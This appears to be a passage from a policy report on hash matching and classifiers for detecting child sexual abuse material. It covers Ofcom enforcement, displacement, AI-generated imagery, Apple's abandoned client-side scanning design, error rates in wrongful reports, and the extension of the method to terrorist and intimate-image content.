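| Files the centre had already flagged to the same provider | 20.7% | 49.2% | 54.9% |

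In 2019 and 2020, half of the files the centre flagged disappeared within a day, but about half of the flagged files were ones it had already reported to the same company. The centre identified these repeats by their cryptographic hashes, so they were exact copies that the simplest hash list would have blocked. The figures leave out resized or compressed copies. Part of the increase in repeats is automatic, because the longer the crawler watches a host, the more files it has already flagged there.

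A company can respond quickly to notices without keeping known files out. Two image hosts in the study each removed at least 90 per cent of the files within a day of a notice, but repeats made up 87.5 per cent of the flagged files at one host and 3.2 per cent at the other. The centre cautions that such rates also depend on whether a site's users post old material or new. The second host may have been matching uploads, or its users may have posted more new material.

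Images of older adolescents took longer to remove than images of younger children and came back more often. Among images of older adolescents, 73.1 per cent were repeats, compared with 46 per cent for younger children. The slowest tenth took at least 56 days to remove, compared with 40 days for younger children. In one case, a provider disputed images of a naked 15-year-old because information online suggested that she was an adult. She was an adult by then, but the pictures had been taken years earlier. The provider eventually removed them all, one of them after nine days.

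The centre classes companies as proactive, reactive, resistant, non-compliant or complicit. Hash lists and notices work only when companies are willing to act on them. When they aren't, pressure on their suppliers can be more effective. One network of image forums was so unresponsive that a tenth of the files took 138 days or more to disappear. When its hosting companies began to withdraw, the content quickly became inaccessible.

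### Ofcom and the file-sharing services

Since March 2025, Ofcom has been pressing small file-sharing services to adopt perceptual hash matching. Its published cases up to September 2026 show unusually clearly what happens when a regulator insists on this.

| Outcome | Services | Did Ofcom open a formal investigation? |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted hash matching | 4 | No |
| Blocked British users | 4 | Yes |
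| Went offline, apparently everywhere | 2 | Yes |
| Still under investigation | 1 | Yes |

The four adopters were 1Fichier, Gofile, Pixeldrain and Transfer.it. According to Ofcom's *Mega's compliance assurances in respect of Transfer.it* (2026), Ofcom asked Mega, which owns Transfer.it, whether the hashes came from people with expertise in identifying CSAM, and Mega then confirmed that it had matching in place for both images and videos.

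None of the seven services that Ofcom formally investigated is known to have adopted hash matching. Ofcom offered informal talks to companies that were already cooperating, so this does not show that such talks work better than formal investigations.

Ofcom counts it as a success that some services have blocked British users. In *Enforcing the Online Safety Act* (2025), it says the blocks have significantly reduced the chance that people in the UK will come across illegal content on those services. That is a reasonable aim for a British regulator, but it does much less for the child in a picture, because the file stays on the server and people in other countries can still download it.

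The remaining case shows how long a company can delay complying. Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Im.ge* (2025) concerns an image host that failed to answer a legally binding request for information due by 1 May 2025. In December Ofcom fined it £20,000 for ignoring two such requests, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, a maximum of £26,000 in total. The company eventually produced a risk assessment dated 3 March 2026, almost a year after the legal deadline for the assessment and about two weeks after the daily penalty would have ended. In July Ofcom provisionally found the assessment inadequate and proposed to treat the service as high-risk. It had not yet decided whether the company had failed in its separate duty to protect users from illegal content, and it had not announced any request for a court order to block the service.

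### Do offenders simply move?

Critics of hash matching object that blocking CSAM in one place only sends offenders to another. The IWF replies that every barrier stops some material from circulating, and that the aim is to narrow the spaces for sharing until it becomes "virtually impossible". Both sides can accept that some people move. They disagree about how many, which a displacement rate would express:

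D = increase elsewhere / decrease at the service that acted.

Suppose a file host adopts matching and uploads of known CSAM there fall by 1,000 a month. If uploads elsewhere rise by 300, D is 0.3 and total uploads fall by 700. If they rise by 1,000, D is 1 and the critics are right about the number of copies. Neither the IWF nor its critics give an estimate of D.

Ofcom's programme produced one clear example of displacement, when two services under investigation redirected their users to Pixeldrain. This shows that traffic can move quickly and that a regulator can follow it. Nobody has reported how many users gave up or where the others went next.

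The largest recent study of deterrence has the same problem. Google shows a warning above the results when someone appears to be searching for CSAM. In February 2025 it changed the warning in several countries, giving less prominence to reporting illegal content and more to the consequences of viewing it and to confidential help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared about 697,000 search sessions in nine of those countries with 372,000 in five countries that had no warning. The new version reduced the share of users who searched for CSAM again in the same session by 3.8 percentage points, relative to the trend in the comparison countries.

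That effect is modest, but it measures only the revision, since the old warning was already in place. The study cannot separate the effect of the new wording from that of the new layout and the direct links to help services. The result suggests that some people respond to a small obstacle, but it does not show that they stopped looking. Umbach and colleagues point out that someone who gave up looks the same in Google's logs as someone who switched to Tor.

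Researchers could get better evidence by choosing several thousand known images and counting how often they appear on file hosts, on peer-to-peer networks and behind links on onion services, before and after a large host adopts matching. If the total stayed the same, the objection would be right, at least for those places. Project Arachnid already collects some of the necessary data, and Ofcom's cases provide approximate dates. But crawlers cannot reach private messages, so an apparent fall could mean that people had moved to encrypted chats.

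Even if every copy moved to another service, matching would still have some use, because fewer people might come across the copies. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* reports a survey that drew 11,470 responses. Half of the respondents said they had first seen CSAM by accident, and 65.3 per cent of CSAM users had first seen it as children. These respondents are not a random sample. But if CSAM use often starts with accidental exposure, moving files from popular services to obscure ones could prevent some people from ever starting, even if committed offenders found the files again within a day.

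### Files that no list contains

A provider can match a newly made picture only after someone has found it, reviewers have confirmed that it is abuse imagery, and the provider has loaded the updated hashes. The finder may be a member of the public, a hotline analyst or a detective searching a seized computer. None of the main organisations seems to publish the average time this process takes.

Suspect files can wait a long time for review. By June 2021, the Canadian centre had a backlog of 32.8 million, about six times the 5.4 million images it had verified. The files all came from websites that carried known CSAM, though some were presumably lawful. While a file waits, people can share copies without any hash list detecting them. The delay also affects the images that matter most to the police, those of children who may still be in danger.

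Classifiers are meant to shorten this gap, and Ofcom now recommends that certain services use technology that can find new material. A classifier learns from many labelled pictures which visual features tend to accompany abuse. It scores each new picture, and the provider chooses the score above which to flag it. Unlike a perceptual hash, which can establish only that a picture closely resembles a particular listed file, a classifier estimates whether an unfamiliar picture shows abuse.

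Hash matching and classifiers make different mistakes. A false hash match occurs when two unrelated pictures have similar patterns of light and dark, and comparing them will usually expose the error. A classifier tends to wrongly flag pictures whose content resembles abuse imagery, such as a family photograph of a child in the bath or a sexual image of a young-looking adult. A reviewer has no confirmed original to compare these with and must judge each picture on its own.

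New CSAM is also rare among all the pictures people upload, so even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms. The share of its flags that are correct is

πt / [πt + (1 − π)f],

where π is the proportion of uploads that are new CSAM, t the share of those the classifier catches and f the share of other pictures it wrongly flags. Suppose that one upload in 100,000 is new CSAM, and that the classifier catches 90 per cent of it and wrongly flags one other picture in 1,000. In 100 million uploads it would find 900 of the 1,000 illegal pictures and flag about 100,000 others, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. These rates are invented, but they explain why a provider would normally want a person to check a classifier's findings before reporting anyone.

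Google's search warning also relies mainly on classifiers, although they analyze the words of a query rather than an image. In March 2025, police in Denmark arrested a former politician in a CSAM case, and many people searched for news about it. Umbach and colleagues think the system counted some of these searches as attempts to find CSAM, which distorted two weeks of their results.

Classifiers and hash lists work best together. Once a reviewer confirms a picture that a classifier has found, its hash can go on a list, and hash matching can then find every later copy.

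### AI-generated material

Generative AI can produce new files faster than anyone can list them. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* records 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Across both years, 65 per cent of these videos were in category A, the most severe.

The total number of AI-generated files grew much less. The IWF assessed 15,036 images and videos over the two years, including 8,029 criminal ones in 2025, so about 7,000 must date from 2024. Almost all of the 2024 files were still images. The number of still images apparently fell to about 4,600 in 2025, which fits the analysts' impression that some producers switched to video as new open-source video models appeared. The IWF warns that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The 8,029 files equal only about 2.5 per cent of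 the 317,101 new images and videos whose hashes the IWF added to its list that year.

NCMEC's figures are larger but need more careful interpretation. In 2025 it received 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI. More than 1.1 million of these were about material Amazon found in training data. They are evidence of what companies collect from the internet, not of how much abuse imagery people generate. More than 182,000 of the other reports involved offenders who possessed AI-generated CSAM, or had made or tried to make it. That is less than 1 per cent of all the reports NCMEC received that year.

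Hash matching can recognise an AI-generated image once it is on a list, just as it can a photograph, but this only helps if copies of the image reappear. Each distinct video that providers reported in 2025 appeared 3.6 times on average, so listing one could be expected to catch further copies. If somebody generates a video and never shares it, reviewing and listing it prevents nothing. A person who can make a new video in minutes also has less reason to seek out old ones.

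Many AI-generated abuse images involve real children. NCMEC has identified more than 275 victims of AI-generated CSAM since 2023, and reports that offenders alter existing abuse images to make new ones. A lightly edited copy may still match the original's perceptual hash, but a new scene with the same child's face will not. Even if all of a child's known images are on the hash lists, the child can therefore continue to appear in files that no provider recognises.

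The new material also adds to the reviewers' work. According to Future of Good, a Canadian news outlet, Project Arachnid cannot tell AI-generated images from authentic ones without human review. Human reviewers may struggle too, since many of the generated images that the IWF's analysts see look indistinguishable from photographs, according to the analysts. Police may then spend days searching for a child who does not exist, and take longer to reach images of real children.

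## Can encrypted services and personal devices be brought into the regime?

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the provider can't usefully check it against a hash list. The main proposal for getting around this is client-side scanning, in which the user's device checks each file against the list before encrypting it. Apple designed a version in 2021 and later dropped it. Neither British nor EU law currently requires any service to use client-side scanning.

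### What encryption did to Meta's reports

When someone sends a photograph through a messaging service without end-to-end encryption, the provider's server receives the photograph and can compute its PhotoDNA hash. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles the photograph before sending it, using a key the server does not have. The scrambled file has no pattern of light and dark for a perceptual hash to measure. A cryptographic hash doesn't help either, because each message uses a fresh key, which turns two copies of one photograph into unrelated strings of bytes.

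The provider can still check material outside the encrypted messages. WhatsApp has encrypted messages by default since 2016, but it made about 1.4 million reports to the CyberTipline in 2023. It can examine profile and group pictures, and recipients can forward an illegal message to it.

Meta began to encrypt Messenger by default in December 2023. In 2024, after allowing for bundling, providers made 7 million fewer reports than in 2023. If the whole drop came from Facebook, which sent 17.8 million reports in 2023, its reports fell by about 39 per cent. The true figure could be higher or lower, because other companies' reports also changed and Meta took months to encrypt everyone's chats.

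A loss on that scale is plausible, since reports from Europe fell steeply when Facebook stopped scanning private messages there in December 2020. Facebook could resume scanning once the law allowed it, but no change in the law will restore matching on Messenger's servers unless Meta also removes the encryption.

### Apple's plan of 2021

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs on their way to iCloud, its online storage service. Apple held the keys to iCloud photographs at the time, so it could have run PhotoDNA on its servers as other companies did. It chose a more elaborate design that would tell it nothing about the pictures in an account until a certain number had matched. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* explains the main stages, which ran as follows:

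1. The phone computed the NeuralHash of a photograph that was about to upload.
2. It looked up the corresponding entry in a list stored on the phone. Apple had "blinded" this list, scrambling every entry with a secret number, so the phone's owner could not read it or find out whether a photograph matched.
3. The phone made a "safety voucher", an encrypted package containing a small copy of the picture, and uploaded it with the photograph.
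4. Apple's server could open the voucher's outer layer only if the photograph matched. Inside was one share of a further key.
5. Once enough photographs had matched, the server could combine the shares and see the small copies of those pictures.
6. An Apple employee would look at them and, if they were CSAM, close the account and report it to NCMEC.

MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) gives the number of matches as 30 to begin with.

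The blinding in step 2 uses a kind of arithmetic in which raising a number to a power is easy but working out which power somebody used is practically impossible. In simplified form, Apple picks a secret power *a* and stores each listed hash *x* as xᵃ. It also publishes a number *g* and the result gᵃ. For a photograph with hash *y*, the phone finds the list entry *P*, picks two random numbers *b* and *c*, and computes

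Q = yᵇ · gᶜ and K = Pᵇ · (gᵃ)ᶜ.

The phone locks the outer layer with K and sends Q along with it. Apple raises Q to its secret power:

Qᵃ = (yᵃ)ᵇ · (gᵃ)ᶜ.

If the photograph is on the list, *P* equals yᵃ, so Apple's result equals K and the layer opens. Otherwise Apple gets a number that does not open the layer. *Apple's CSAM System … Walking A Fine Balance?* (2021) identifies the method as private set intersection, which the IWF also recommends to companies. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) describes Apple's contribution as a version that reveals the matches only when their number exceeds a threshold.

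The threshold relies on secret sharing, which is easiest to see with a threshold of two. Suppose the further key is 7. The phone picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and puts a different point from that line in each voucher, perhaps (1, 10) in the first and (2, 13) in the second. A single point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it can cross the axis at any value, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. For a threshold of 30, the phone uses a curve that takes 30 points to determine.

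Requiring 30 matches also makes false accusations much rarer. Someone with 10,000 innocent photographs, each with a one in 10,000 chance of a false match, would have one false match on average. The chance of 30 or more is below one in 10³² if the errors are independent. They may not be, since NeuralHash is weakest on faces and many people keep hundreds of similar portraits. The threshold also means that a person with 20 known abuse images in iCloud would never have come to Apple's attention.

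### Why Apple withdrew it

Critics of Apple's system objected to its purpose and to what else it might do. Hardly anyone disputed its security proofs, according to *Crypto in Context*, a paper on the social side of cryptographic design.

Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). Apple explained why in a 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child safety group about to start a public campaign. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that the company could not carry out the plan "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users", as quoted in TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning* (2023). He thought scanning would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit and could implicate innocent people. He also warned that looking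 for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance", as quoted in AppleInsider's *Apple provides detailed reasoning behind abandoning iPhone CSAM detection*.

In 2021 Apple had answered that last worry by promising to refuse any government request to search for other material. By 2023 it evidently no longer thought the promise was enough. The Heat Initiative still believed the original plan had made Apple a leader in privacy.

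### Suing Apple for not scanning

Two survivors, using pseudonyms, then sued Apple in *Amy v. Apple*, a proposed class action, arguing that iCloud was defective because Apple had not installed any tool for detecting known CSAM. Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case in July 2026. The plaintiffs cannot refile but may still appeal, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026).

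The ruling rests on Section 230, the American law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Goldman (2026), in *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, reproduces the main passages. The plaintiffs had relied on an earlier case in which Twitter could be sued over a faulty system for reporting abuse, because Twitter could repair that system without monitoring anyone's posts. Wise found that Apple could not avoid monitoring in the same way, because a tool that detects CSAM has to examine users' files. A duty to install one would therefore treat Apple as a publisher, which Section 230 forbids. Apple had not broken the duty to report CSAM either, because it had never identified any.

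Wise was unhappy with the result. She called the victims "the collateral damage of our ineffective legal landscape" and wrote that lawmakers who want companies to scan must require it. But such a law would raise Fourth Amendment problems.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who follows Section 230 cases, complains that Wise mentioned encryption only twice, although he considers it central to Apple's decision. He argues that people's files should stay private even in the cloud, and that forced scanning would give hostile governments a way to access them. This is a serious argument against compulsion, but encryption explains only part of what Apple did. When Apple introduced end-to-end encryption for iCloud photographs in December 2022, it made the feature optional and kept the keys for everyone who did not turn it on, so it could have matched those users' photographs on its servers.

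Apple still faces a suit by West Virginia, whose attorney general accuses it of letting people store and share CSAM on iCloud. Douglas (2026) reports in *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court* that the case stayed in state court in July 2026.

### The argument over scanning on the device

The IWF favours a simpler design called upload prevention, in which the app hashes a file before encrypting it and refuses to send it if the hash is on the list. IWF's *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments* presents this as a way to stop known images from spreading while protecting privacy. The app would not have to tell anybody about the match, since the aim is to block the file.

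| | Matching on the server | Apple's plan | Upload prevention that only blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the comparison takes place | Provider's server | Phone and server together | User's device |
| When the provider learns of a match | At once | After about 30 matches | Never |
| What happens to the file | Provider removes it | It uploads, and Apple may later close the account | It never leaves the device |
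| Can it lead to a police report? | Yes | Yes | No |

Supporters say this leaves the encryption intact. The message still travels in a form that only the recipient can read, and a user who sends nothing on the list notices no difference. Supporters also compare it to the checks for viruses and dangerous links that devices already run.

The best-known reply is *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), by Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and twelve other computer security and cryptography specialists. They argue that client-side scanning is a form of bulk interception, because a scanner on every phone examines everyone's files, whether or not they are suspected of anything, while a wiretap targets a suspect. The scanner also runs on a device that holds photographs and notes its owner never meant to share, and only a software setting limits the search to files leaving the device.

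Their second argument is the familiar one that a government could add other material to the list, such as a political cartoon. Outsiders could not check for this, because the list is blinded to stop offenders from reading it.

Apple tried to prevent this by accepting only hashes supplied by at least two child protection organisations under different governments. Its reviewers would also see the matching pictures before anyone reported them. A single government could not easily have got a cartoon past both safeguards. But both were Apple's policies, and a government with power over the company could demand a different list or different reviewers. Upload prevention offers less protection against such misuse, because no person looks at a match and the sender of a blocked cartoon would have little chance of proving what had happened.

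In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials in British intelligence, disagreed with the critics. They found no reason why client-side scanning could not work safely in many situations, provided that its designers dealt with each risk in turn. Supporters can add that Apple and Google already control the software on nearly every phone, so a government able to coerce them could demand a scanner whether or not one exists.

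This last point is right about what is technically possible, but having a scanner in place makes a demand much easier than this suggests. A company can object in court that it would have to build a new surveillance system and install it on a billion phones, but it loses that objection if it already runs a scanner and only has to add an entry to a list. The critics therefore have the stronger argument about expansion, at least until outsiders can verify what a list contains.

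*Bugs in our Pockets* also warns that client-side scanning creates new points of attack. Server matching keeps the program and the list with the provider, while client-side scanning puts the program on users' devices, where anyone can study it for weaknesses. In August 2021, researchers extracted Apple's NeuralHash from iPhones and, within days, produced harmless-looking pictures whose hashes collided. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a second, secret hash on its server would catch such collisions. That defence is available only if matching pictures reach a server, so an app that blocks files entirely on the device could not use it.

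The surveillance objection is much weaker against upload prevention. If nobody learns of a match, the scan adds nothing to what a company or government knows about the user. The remaining concern is closer to censorship than to spying. But keeping matches secret also removes most of the benefit for the police, because a blocked sender keeps the image, can try another app, and never appears in a CyberTipline report. A government that had persuaded people to accept blocking might soon want the reports as well.

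### Where the law has come down

In July 2026 the European Parliament kept end-to-end encrypted chats out of the temporary scanning rules (Euronews, *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime*, 2026), and the regulation now in force expressly excludes them. Negotiators on the permanent law had provisionally agreed on the same exclusion by June. Meister took that provisional exclusion to rule out client-side scanning too (*Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, 2026).

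The exclusion held through the autumn. In *Chat Control 2*, a post for a Swedish campaign site, Alexandersson (2026) describes a Council document that still limited voluntary scanning to messages without end-to-end encryption. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports the same position for late November. But a German diplomatic cable of 18 November showed that some governments saw the exclusion as something to bargain with. France's representative described giving up the scanning of encrypted content as a concession to the Parliament, according to *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the talks.

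Ireland, which chairs the Council, has reportedly proposed withdrawing part of that concession. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) cites a document leaked on 1 December that would delete the express protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning. The deletion would not oblige any service to scan, so Signal could carry on as before. It would mainly affect companies that want to scan but currently lack a clear legal basis.

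Nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Breyer is a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law. The negotiators next meet on 8 December and hope to finish that day. If they fail, the temporary rules, with their exclusion, continue until April 2028.

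Britain has reached a similar position less directly. The Online Safety Act bars Ofcom's codes from recommending that services scan the contents of private messages, and the measures of November 2026 do not include client-side scanning. Ofcom's remaining option is its power to issue technology notices, which it has not used. Ofcom says it has no power over users' devices, but a messaging company controls its own app on those devices, and Ofcom has not settled whether a notice could require the company to put a scanner in the app.

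Hash matching thus detects a file when a company that can read it transmits or stores it. A known image on a laptop or memory stick is just as illegal, but hash matching will not find it there. The police also have much less evidence on which to base a search warrant if the owner never uploads anything or uses only encrypted services. A copy of an AI model's weights on a private computer would be equally hard to find, unless the hardware that runs such models had built-in checks.

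## Who is wrongly flagged, and has the machinery spread to other content?

Most people whose files providers scan have done nothing wrong, but providers still report some of them. The number is hard to estimate because the usual figures combine false matches with correct matches of pictures that are legal in the country concerned.

### What the police figures count

Campaigners against scanning often quote police figures for the share of NCMEC's reports that turn out to be criminal, but the forces did not all count the same thing.

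| Country and period | Reports | Share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2023 | 180,287 | 50% | Reports relevant under German criminal law |
| Germany, 2024 | 205,728 | 52% | The same |
| Germany, January to May 2026 | 91,242 | About 60% | The same |
| Ireland, 2020 | 4,192 | 20% | Reports that the police confirmed as CSAM |
| Switzerland, around 2021 | Not given | 20% or less | Reports relevant under Swiss criminal law |
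| Denmark, 2024 | 10,918 | 19% | Cases opened, as a share of reports |

The German share for 2023 is based on the 89,336 relevant reports reported in a government answer that the Bundestag (2025) published. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained the Irish figures from the police in 2022. The Swiss figure comes from the federal police, but it has circulated mainly through Breyer and other opponents of scanning.

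These shares do not measure how often hash matching is wrong. The police may set aside a report because the picture is lawful, because they cannot tell how old the person is, or because the report does not concern a picture. Danish police may also open one case for several reports about the same user.

The Irish figures come closest to counting real mistakes, because the police classed 471 reports, or 11 per cent, as not CSAM. The figures do not show whether a hash, a classifier or a person flagged those 471. About two thirds of all the reports were neither confirmed as CSAM nor classed as mistakes. The council's main complaint was that the police kept data on people they had cleared. Ireland received 13,334 reports in 2024, but the country has not published how many were criminal.

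Latvia told the European Commission that it had 30 reports in 2024, while NCMEC counted 6,618 concerning the country. Latvia leaves out every report that did not lead to criminal proceedings, and many of the reports contained no sign of an offence connected with Latvia, so the gap does not show that 99.5 per cent of them were worthless.

A report about a lawful picture can still do harm. Meister quotes Donata Vogtschmidt, a Left Party member of the German parliament, who objects that such reports intrude on minors' own intimate privacy. Even if the match was correct, strangers at a company, at NCMEC and in the police may have looked at a teenager's private photograph that broke no German law.

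### What the companies' error rates count

Companies that scan private messages in the EU must report their errors to the European Commission. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), its second evaluation of voluntary scanning, covers 2023 and 2024. Only three of the five companies supplied a usable error rate, and each calculated it differently.

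| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash matches that a human reviewer did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored after users appealed |
| Yubo, a French social app | 20% | 13% | Automatic flags for grooming or new CSAM on which moderators took no action |

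Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate. LinkedIn found three images in two years and had no errors to report.

Google's rate is the only one specific to hash matching. About one match in 90 failed human review in 2023, and one in 183 in 2024. The evaluation does not include the reasons. Some of the 28 files that failed may have matched by chance. Others may have been correct copies of something that should not have been on the list, or pictures on which two reviewers disagreed.

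An error rate of 1 per cent and the claim of one false match in 50 billion could both be true, because the two figures have different denominators. Google divides its errors by the files it flagged, while the one-in-50-billion figure divides them by the files or pairs of files compared. In 2023, for example, Microsoft processed 11.7 billion items worldwide and identified about 32,000 as CSAM. If 1 per cent of those were wrong, there would be about 320 errors, or one for every 37 million items processed.

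The European Commission confuses precision with the false positive rate. It cites Thorn's claim that its classifier can reach 99 per cent precision and explains this as "a 0.1% false positive rate". Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so at 99 per cent, one flag in a hundred is wrong. The false positive rate is the share of innocent pictures that the classifier flags, and precision alone is not enough to calculate it.

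Meta's rate is low partly because it counts only errors that users contested successfully. In 2023 users appealed decisions on about 254,500 items, 7 per cent of the total, and won fewer than one in 20. If the uncontested decisions were wrong as often as the contested ones, the true error rate would be 4.6 per cent, about 14 times what Meta reported. The real figure is probably lower, since people who know they are innocent have more reason to appeal, but some of them will have given up or been too embarrassed to try.

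Google reinstated 10 of the 297 accounts whose owners appealed against closure in 2023, and 19 of 216 in 2024. The Commission declined to draw conclusions from such figures because the companies had not explained why they reversed their decisions.

Yubo's much higher rates are consistent with the expected weakness of classifiers, which have to judge unfamiliar material. But the rates cover both conversations and pictures, so they cannot show how often an image classifier is wrong. They also describe flags before human review, and a false flag that a moderator dismisses may never reach the police.

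### Two fathers and a classifier

The best-known wrongful reports came from a classifier. In August 2022 Kashmir Hill of the New York Times described the cases of two American fathers, identified only as Mark and Cassio. In February 2021 Mark's young son, in San Francisco, had painful genital swelling. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, and the doctor then prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone automatically copied the photographs to Google's servers.

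Two days later Google disabled his account. Mark lost his email, his contacts, years of family photographs and his phone number, which was also with Google. The San Francisco police obtained a warrant for the account's contents, and the investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Google still refused to restore the account. Cassio, in Houston, had photographed his son at a paediatrician's request. The police cleared him after he showed them his messages with the doctor, but he too permanently lost his account.

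A classifier that Google developed in 2018 to find new abuse images flagged both sets of photographs. Hash matching could not have caught them, because they were new and not on any list. Google said that an employee reviews such pictures before the company reports them. If so, the reviewer also missed the mistake, perhaps because a reviewer cannot tell from a close-up of a child's genitals that a doctor asked for it.

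Such mistakes can even appear as successes in official statistics. According to Hill, NCMEC alerted the authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021, including the two boys.

The new British requirement to look for unlisted material applies only to public content, so it would not cover a photograph in a private backup like Mark's.

Some wrongful accusations involve no image recognition. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes a notice that Germany's federal police sent in 2025 to Flokinet, a hosting company. The police demanded the removal of two videos, one showing the composer Hans Zimmer at work and the other a song by a Spanish opera singer. Flokinet hosted neither video. Its server had only offered another way to watch YouTube, and had been offline for six months. The police said that they automatically collect links from criminal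 platforms and ask hosts to delete the content. They withdrew the notice later that week, after Meister sent them questions.

Members of the public also often report material that is legal. Stopline, an Austrian hotline, has handled more than 392,000 reports since 1998, and on average 25 per cent concerned illegal material. It covers Nazi propaganda as well as CSAM, so the figure is not directly comparable with the companies' rates. But reports from people who saw something disturbing are clearly less accurate than matches against a list of files that reviewers have confirmed.

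### Terrorist content and the Christchurch video

Privacy campaigners have long predicted that a system built to find CSAM would later search for other things. Hash matching spread to extremist content in 2016, seven years after Microsoft donated PhotoDNA. That June, Farid and the Counter Extremism Project, an American campaign group, presented a similar tool for extremist images, video and audio. In December, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes of terrorist images and videos. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which the four companies founded in 2017, now runs it.

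No law required the companies to create the database, although European governments had been pressing them to act. A company that finds a match decides under its own rules whether to remove the file. This discretion is necessary because terrorist footage has lawful uses that CSAM lacks. The same clip can be propaganda on one account and part of a news report or evidence of a war crime on another.

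The most severe public test came on 15 March 2019, when a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the first attack live on Facebook. Facebook said that month that fewer than 200 people watched the live broadcast. The first user report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. People viewed the video about 4,000 times before Facebook removed it, and by then at least one person had posted a copy elsewhere.

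Facebook then began matching uploads against the video. In the first 24 hours it removed 1.5 million copies, including more than 1.2 million (80 per cent) that it blocked before anyone could see them. Up to 300,000 copies appeared on the site before Facebook took them down. The true success rate was lower than 80 per cent, because the total leaves out copies that Facebook never found.

Facebook added more than 800 visually distinct versions of the Christchurch video to the shared database, and also had to use audio matching because some re-recorded versions were hard to recognise visually. Steinebach had tested PhotoDNA only on ordinary copies of still pictures, whereas many people were deliberately spreading the Christchurch video, and some altered it to avoid detection.

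At first the database covered only material from organisations on a United Nations sanctions list, which would have excluded material from a lone gunman. In response to the attack, the companies added footage that attackers film themselves, and in 2021 the forum announced that it would include manifestos too.

Britain is now making this voluntary practice nearly mandatory. Ofcom proposed hash matching for terrorist content in June 2025, and the November 2026 measures include it, though they still need Parliament's approval.

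### Intimate images of adults

Sexual images of adults are harder to list than CSAM because most of them are lawful. The rest are usually unlawful because the person shown did not agree to publication, which a reviewer cannot tell from the picture.

StopNCII, a service that a British charity launched with Meta in 2021, relies on the person in an image to report it. Adults select the picture on their own device, which computes a hash and sends only the hash to participating platforms. This keeps the picture private, but it also means no reviewer can confirm what the picture shows before its hash goes on the list. Someone could submit the hash of an embarrassing but lawful photograph of a politician, so platforms need to look at the matched image before relying on the match.

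Ofcom acknowledges this difference in its draft code for intimate images. A hash is "verified" if somebody had determined that the content was intimate image abuse by the time the hash entered the database, and "unverified" otherwise.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 works through removal requests instead of a shared list. After receiving a valid request, a platform must look for identical copies, which amounts to hash matching within a single service. The Act also covers realistic AI-generated images. Civil liberties groups objected that people could use false requests to remove lawful material, especially since platforms have only 48 hours to act.

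Britain has gone further by recommending that services look for these images before anyone complains. Ofcom consulted on the idea in 2025, then brought its decision forward, citing the need to protect women and girls. It announced the decision on 18 May in *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026). Ofcom suggests that services use a database such as StopNCII's, and it expected the change to take effect in the autumn, subject to Parliament.

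### Public choice or a slippery slope?

Hash matching has spread to other content, as predicted. People still disagree about why it spread and whether anything will stop it from reaching lawful political speech.

On one reading, democratic institutions identified serious harms and chose a tool that already worked. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2, and Ofcom published its proposals and invited objections. Lawmakers have also set limits. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, a technology notice can order a search of private messages for CSAM, but only of public material for terrorist content. The technology doesn't require this distinction, so Parliament was evidently able to set different rules for different kinds of content.

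On the other reading, the tool's existence made the new uses much more likely. The terrorist database is the best evidence for this view, because four companies created it without a vote in any parliament and later widened its scope. Each extension was also easier than the last. By the time Ofcom considered intimate images, large platforms already had the software, the staff and years of experience with shared lists, so they would have struggled to argue that matching was impractical.

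The IWF replies that using CSAM detection tools against political opponents "would fall outside their permitted scope" and have legal consequences. The EU's temporary exception does limit scanning to combating child sexual abuse. But a legislature can change the scope it has set, and a government that controls its courts has little reason to fear legal consequences.

Hash matching can also be used to censor political content. In 2019 researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, found that the Chinese messaging app WeChat used a list of cryptographic hashes to censor politically sensitive images in private chats. WeChat did not need a Western list of abuse imagery to do this. This suggests that a government's power over companies matters more than whether they already match CSAM, though an existing matching system would make the government's demands easier to meet.

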